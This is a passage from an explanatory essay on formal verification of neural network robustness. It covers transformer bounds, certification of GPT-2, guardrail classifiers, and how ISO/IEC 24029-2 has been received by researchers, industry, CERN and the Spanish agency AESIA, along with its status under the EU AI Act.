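Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, are harder to verify because they multiply values that both depend on the input. Suppose q and k can each be anything from −1 to 1. The plane q − k + 1 is an upper bound on their product. It is exact at q = −1, k = 1, but at q = 1, k = −1 it gives 3 when the product is −1. The plane k − q + 1 is also an upper bound, but it is exact at the second point and gives 3 at the first. Earlier work always used the same plane, while Liu and colleagues use an optimiser to blend the two.

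They tested the new method on ten sentiment classifiers with one to six layers, which classify reviews as positive or not. Over 1,400 tasks, they looked for the largest change to the numbers representing a single word that provably leaves the classification the same. In six-layer models, the new method certified changes up to 3.6 times as large as the earlier method did. If a synonym's numbers lie within the certified distance, swapping it in won't change the classification. The proof doesn't cover paraphrases that change several words.

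*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) covers networks as large as GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters. Its method tries to certify that the model's next token, a word or part of a word, stays the same when the numbers representing the text change by up to 0.002. The method relies on a safety factor. With a factor of 1.5, it certified 54% of 50 samples, but some certificates in the wider tests were wrong. A factor of 2 removed the known errors and lowered the share certified to 40%. The evidence for that factor comes from random samples and attacks, so I would not count the result as a proof in the standard's sense.

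Current language models are often thousands of times larger than GPT-2. Memory is one bottleneck, since the bounds for a large network may not fit on one GPU. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) adopts two techniques used in training large models to spread the work over several GPUs. Generating text adds another difficulty, because each token affects the next. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) applies model checking to text generation, using a logic for statements about probability. GPT-2 chooses from 50,257 tokens, so a ten-token continuation has about 10⁴⁷ possibilities, too many for any tool to go through.

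Faster computers would not remove the other obstacle: nobody has a formal definition of a correct answer in open text. A classifier has a label that should stay the same, but a chatbot can give the same advice in many different words, so requiring identical text would reject good answers. Requiring only the same next token would be too weak, since "You should" can begin both good and dangerous advice. The inputs are also hard to define, because no formula covers all the ways of rephrasing a question. According to NIST, the US standards institute, *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2026) proved that no fixed set of guardrails is robust against every adaptive prompt, though this does not rule out proofs over a defined set of inputs.

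One way around the problem is to verify a small classifier that screens messages before they reach the language model. The competition includes two such classifiers, the safeNLP networks. One recognises when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine, and the other recognises medical questions. To build the benchmark, researchers generated rewordings of each sentence, used a language model to turn them into lists of 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box that contained the results. The winning tool proved that the classifier gives the right answer throughout the box in 418 cases and found counterexamples in the other 662. A counterexample may be a point in the box that corresponds to no actual sentence, and a new rewording may fall outside the box. The proof also doesn't cover the language model that produces the numbers.

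## How have researchers, industry and regulators received it?

Few people outside the standards committees have written about ISO/IEC 24029-2. A search for it on the preprint server arXiv returned six papers, none of which presents a verification tool. Two of them predate the standard and only list the project, *Trusted Artificial Intelligence* (2021) in a table and *AI at work* (2021) at the end of an overview of testing standards. *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (2025), a survey, lists the standard in its bibliography along with more than twenty other standards.

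Wang and colleagues took their definition of a domain from the standard, although they cited the 2022 draft eight months after the final version had come out. They reviewed more than 400 papers and 15 standards and still named standardised certification as an open problem, so they apparently did not think the draft had solved it. The remaining two papers criticise the standard.

Six papers are limited evidence, since the search misses work in journals and company documents, and engineers who apply a standard rarely write a paper about it. Still, it is not surprising that verification researchers have passed over this one, because they already share a file format for stating properties, VNN-LIB, and the annual competition. In *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN*, Fink, Adiego and colleagues describe both as a normal part of work in the field. Access is another obstacle.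 Tamponi and colleagues point out that copyright keeps standards from being freely available, so researchers often use other definitions of robustness.

### Are worst-case proofs any use in a factory?

Windmann, Lyashenko and colleagues (2025) argue in *Industrial AI Robustness Card* that standards such as ISO/IEC 24029-2 emphasise worst-case guarantees that are "not broadly applicable" to typical industrial uses. The team, from a university in Hamburg, Siemens and the Fraunhofer research organisation, instead proposes a form on which developers record a model's purpose, the conditions it should handle, and its results in stress tests, such as simulated sensor faults of increasing severity. They tried the form on a model that predicts the penicillin concentration in a simulated fermentation tank.

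They argue in part that formal verification cannot cope with complex models that learn from data. They cite a survey for this and did not try a formal method on the penicillin model. The claim is too strong as a general statement, given what the tools in the verification competition can do. But many models for sensor data are recurrent networks, which feed their own results back into the next calculation, and Fink and colleagues consider these much harder to verify.

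They also object that a stability guarantee often doesn't tell a factory which real disturbances a model can tolerate. That is true of a proof that every reading may change by some tiny amount, but an engineer can prove other things. Suppose a temperature sensor drifts by up to 0.1 degrees an hour:

*x′ₜ = xₜ + d·t, for every d between 0 and 0.1*

Here xₜ is the correct reading after t hours and d is the unknown rate of drift. This is a fairly easy problem for a verifier because it has only one unknown, and a proof would cover every rate in the range, not just the rates tried in a stress test. The formal approach fails when nobody can express the fault as a formula, which is the case for many faults in a factory.

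### The complaint about vagueness

Tamponi and colleagues published the fullest criticism in November 2025, which covers the whole European approach to robustness standards. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be robust but leaves metrics and thresholds to standards. According to the paper, nobody can set them for AI in general, because a developer first has to say which aspect of performance should stay stable and which changes it should withstand, and both depend on the use, the data and the type of model.

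One comparison covers two networks that detect disease in medical images. Researchers tested the first, which detects kidney cancer in tissue samples, with six kinds of adversarial attack at three strengths each. The developers of the second, which detects tuberculosis in chest X-rays, trained it on images from a hospital in Shenzhen and tested it on American images to see whether it still worked on a different population. Both teams used the same metric to measure the drop in accuracy, but neither test would have revealed much about the other network.

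They call Part 1 of the 24029 series highly generic. They say only, in half a sentence, that Part 2 describes formal methods and that Europe has not adopted it. Their main complaint is that the series covers only neural networks and treats them as all alike, and they doubt that Part 3 will supply all the missing detail. The complaint about uniformity seems a little unfair to Part 2, whose table of contents has a clause on types of network and method. They also don't discuss Part 2's rules on domains and stability criteria, which already require a developer to write down much of what these critics want specified.

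As a remedy, they propose general standards that would set out principles and terms, and standards for each sector that would list the relevant perturbations, with their causes and countermeasures. The European standards bodies would also maintain a repository of good practice, to which companies could contribute new methods and their own experience. The repository would point to suitable benchmarks and to regulatory sandboxes, where companies test systems under an authority's supervision.

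The best reply is that a guide to methods should not set thresholds. A limit on pixel changes would be pointless for the tuberculosis network, because no such limit describes the difference between Chinese and American patients. A single threshold for all uses would be either too strict for most of them or too lax for the dangerous ones. A sector can add its own threshold to a common method, and its engineers can then use the same tools and vocabulary as everyone else. Tamponi and colleagues report that the European Commission's Joint Research Centre similarly wants a few general requirements, with sector-specific ones only where strictly necessary.

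Part 2 took more than three years from proposal to publication, and writing a separate robustness standard for each field, such as medicine, education, employment or policing, would mean repeating that effort many times. A repository would be faster to update, but somebody would have to judge the quality of contributions.

This reply is adequate for Part 2, which was presented only as a methodology, but not for the AI Act. The Commission's request to the standards bodies calls for concrete, verifiable specifications and at least a range of technical options with guidance on how to apply them. If no sector writes down its thresholds, each company will choose its own, as the critics fear.

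### What CERN and Spain have made of it

Fink and colleagues need guidance because CERN is exploring neural networks for controlling accelerators and industrial plant, and the existing safety standard for the process industry does not cover such networks. They write that ISO/IEC 24029, along with a standard for cars and a technical report on functional safety, recommends formal methods for high-risk systems.

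The published scope of Part 2 does not support that reading. It covers how to "select, apply and manage" formal methods (ISO, 2023), which is not the same as recommending them, and it does not mention risk levels or when anyone should use these methods. The claim may be true of the other two documents, and the paid part of the standard could contain such a recommendation.

The CERN team also attributes to the three documents a workflow in which a safety engineer states a requirement, such as that a temperature must never exceed 60°C, a control engineer makes it precise, and a specialist in formal methods encodes it for a tool. The public text of Part 2 doesn't divide the roles this way, so the workflow is probably the team's own synthesis. It is sensible because misunderstandings between these professions are a common source of wrong specifications.

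The vocabulary has not settled either. In one CERN study, engineers used "reachability" to describe whether a cooling-tower network could ever output a fan speed in a given range. They checked this by looking for a counterexample to the claim that no input produces such a speed. In Part 2, reachability is about the states an agent gets into over time, so a CERN engineer and a reader of the standard could use the same word for different proofs.

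The most extensive official use of Part 2 outside ISO's own work is probably the *Robustness guideline* (2025), a non-binding guide to the AI Act from AESIA, the Spanish agency that supervises AI. The guideline describes stability, sensitivity, relevance and reachability at length, and borrows the standard's example of a car rotated by 5 degrees. For design and development, it advises identifying recognised characteristics and checking separability, which matches the headings in clause 7 almost word for word. Its references include a committee draft from September 2021, so some of the material may predate the published standard.

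AESIA goes further than the standard in places. It extends the properties to other kinds of AI, such as decision trees, and says that developers of high-risk systems must verify both local and global robustness. Requiring global robustness of image classifiers is unrealistic unless the developer may choose a weak definition of it.

In one of its worked examples, a system that helps decide on promotions, AESIA concludes that no suitable formal method is available and chooses statistical and empirical ones. In another, a system that detects false reports to the police, small changes in wording should not alter the result. AESIA calls this property sensitivity, but under the standard's definitions it is stability. The suggested test replaces 5% of the words at random. For a report of 200 words and a vocabulary of 10,000, there are about 10⁵⁶ ways to do that, so the test can estimate how often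 random replacements alter the result but cannot show that none do.

### Part 3 and statistical methods

In the draft of Part 3, dated 8 December 2025, ISO (2025) states that formal methods can demonstrate robustness under "locally varying conditions" and that statistical methods can explore those conditions more widely. This division fits the limits of formal tools, which work best on small regions around one input.

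Statistical tests can also deal with conditions that nobody can define. The draft gives the example of a speech recogniser for the German of Germany, which people might use with Austrian German. No formula turns one into the other, but a developer can collect Austrian recordings and measure how much accuracy drops. With formal methods, the developer has to specify the expected response beforehand. In a statistical test, the choice of data can replace part of that specification, which is convenient but makes a poor choice harder to notice.

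Statistical methods do not provide certainty. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most one in a million takes about 3 million random trials without a failure. The draft includes methods that steer the sampling towards rare failures and need fewer trials. It also states that statistical approaches can explore the entire input space, which is true only in the sense that a sample can come from any part of it. The experts are more cautious about agents that act repeatedly. They warn that sampling can miss dangerous sequences, and recommend it only when the output space is small enough.

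Part 3 cites the 2023 text of Part 2 as a normative reference, which means that some or all of the cited content counts as a requirement of Part 3. ISO's experts nevertheless wrote a new definition of stability for Part 3, which requires the output to stay "invariant" when specified perturbations change the input. Part 2 treats stability as a matter of degree, so one network can be more stable than another, whereas invariance is all or nothing. If a network estimates the distance to the next car as 20.00 metres, and as 20.01 metres after a little noise is added to the input, it satisfies a Part 2 stability property with a tolerance of 5 centimetres, but its output is not invariant.

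The draft instead treats keeping an output within a certain neighbourhood as a matter of sensitivity, so the same test could have different names in two standards of one series. According to a note in the draft, the concepts are only "partly aligned" because they have different uses, but shared definitions would have been better. The draft also describes robustness as maintaining performance "under any circumstances", an impossible criterion that Part 2 had dropped.

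Part 3 addresses the complaint about vague thresholds. For its main methods, it requires the developer to set a threshold before the assessment, based on the task and context, and to justify it in writing. The system counts as robust in that respect if the measured drop or failure rate stays below the threshold. The developer can still set a lax threshold at the start, but can't choose one to fit the results.

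Part 3 is not yet a standard. ISO lists it at the "close of voting" stage, which it reached on 28 April 2026 according to ISO's record in the Serbian standards catalogue.

### National editions and a stalled European one

Several countries have adopted Part 2. A retailer's entry for ISO (2023) lists identical editions in Denmark, Norway, India and Australia, and an equivalent one in Britain. For an identical edition, the national standards body publishes the same text under its own number. This makes the standard easier to cite in a national contract, but it does not show that companies use it.

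European adoption looked likely at first. The British draft of July 2022, BSI's *Draft BS ENISO/IEC 24029-2* (2022), had "EN", for European standard, in its title. BSI's *PWI NWIP adoption of ISO/IEC 24029-2* invited comments on a proposal to adopt the text in Europe. The last stage recorded in CEN/CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 24029-2* is the close of a review on 10 January 2023, before the international standard was published.

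The project seems to have stalled there. Tamponi and colleagues still described Part 2 as unadopted in late 2025, and the catalogue in iTeh's *CEN/CLC/JTC 21* lists Part 1 but not Part 2. The national editions also suggest that Part 2 has not become a European standard. CEN members must adopt every European standard and put "EN" in its number, but BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 24029-2:2023* (2024) and Norwegian Standards' *NS-ISO/IEC 24029-2:2023* (May 2025) lack those letters. CEN/CENELEC published Part 1 in December 2023. No public explanation exists for the difference, but Part 1 is a report without requirements, which is easier to agree on.

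### Does it count under the AI Act?

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate level" of robustness. A company may show this in its own way, but following a harmonised standard is easier. European standards bodies write these standards at the Commission's request. Once the Commission publishes a reference to one in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a company following it meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

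Part 2 is not a harmonised standard, and European adoption alone would not make it one. Tamponi and colleagues call Part 1 a harmonised standard in one passage, but this must be a mistake, because Part 1 is a technical report and contains no requirements to conform to.

The AI trustworthiness framework, prEN 18229, is supposed to cover robustness. It is meant to give companies with high-risk systems the presumption of conformity, according to StandICT.eu's *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements*. The original deadline for the standards was 30 April 2025. ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2025), a Serbian record, shows a combined draft on accuracy and robustness whose comment period ended on 6 January 2026. The committee has since split that draft, and robustness is now Part 5 of the framework, a project that began only on 4 August 2026, according to DIN's *AI trustworthiness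 framework*. AESIA's guide still directs readers to prEN 18229-2 for robustness, but StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* shows that this number now belongs to a part on transparency.

The public record of the robustness project includes a title, a start date and a committee but no list of references, so it is unclear whether the new text will cite ISO/IEC 24029-2. A mention in the bibliography would have no legal effect, but a normative reference would make the cited passages conditions for anyone who wants the presumption of conformity. Such a reference would also benefit Numalis, the editor's company, which sells software for robustness assessments.

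A conditional reference seems more likely than a general one, since the Commission asked for a range of technical options. Developers would then have to follow Part 2 if they chose formal methods, but not if they chose statistical ones. Even a general reference would not make proofs compulsory, because harmonised standards are voluntary, but a company that did not follow the standard would have to convince the authorities without a presumption of conformity.
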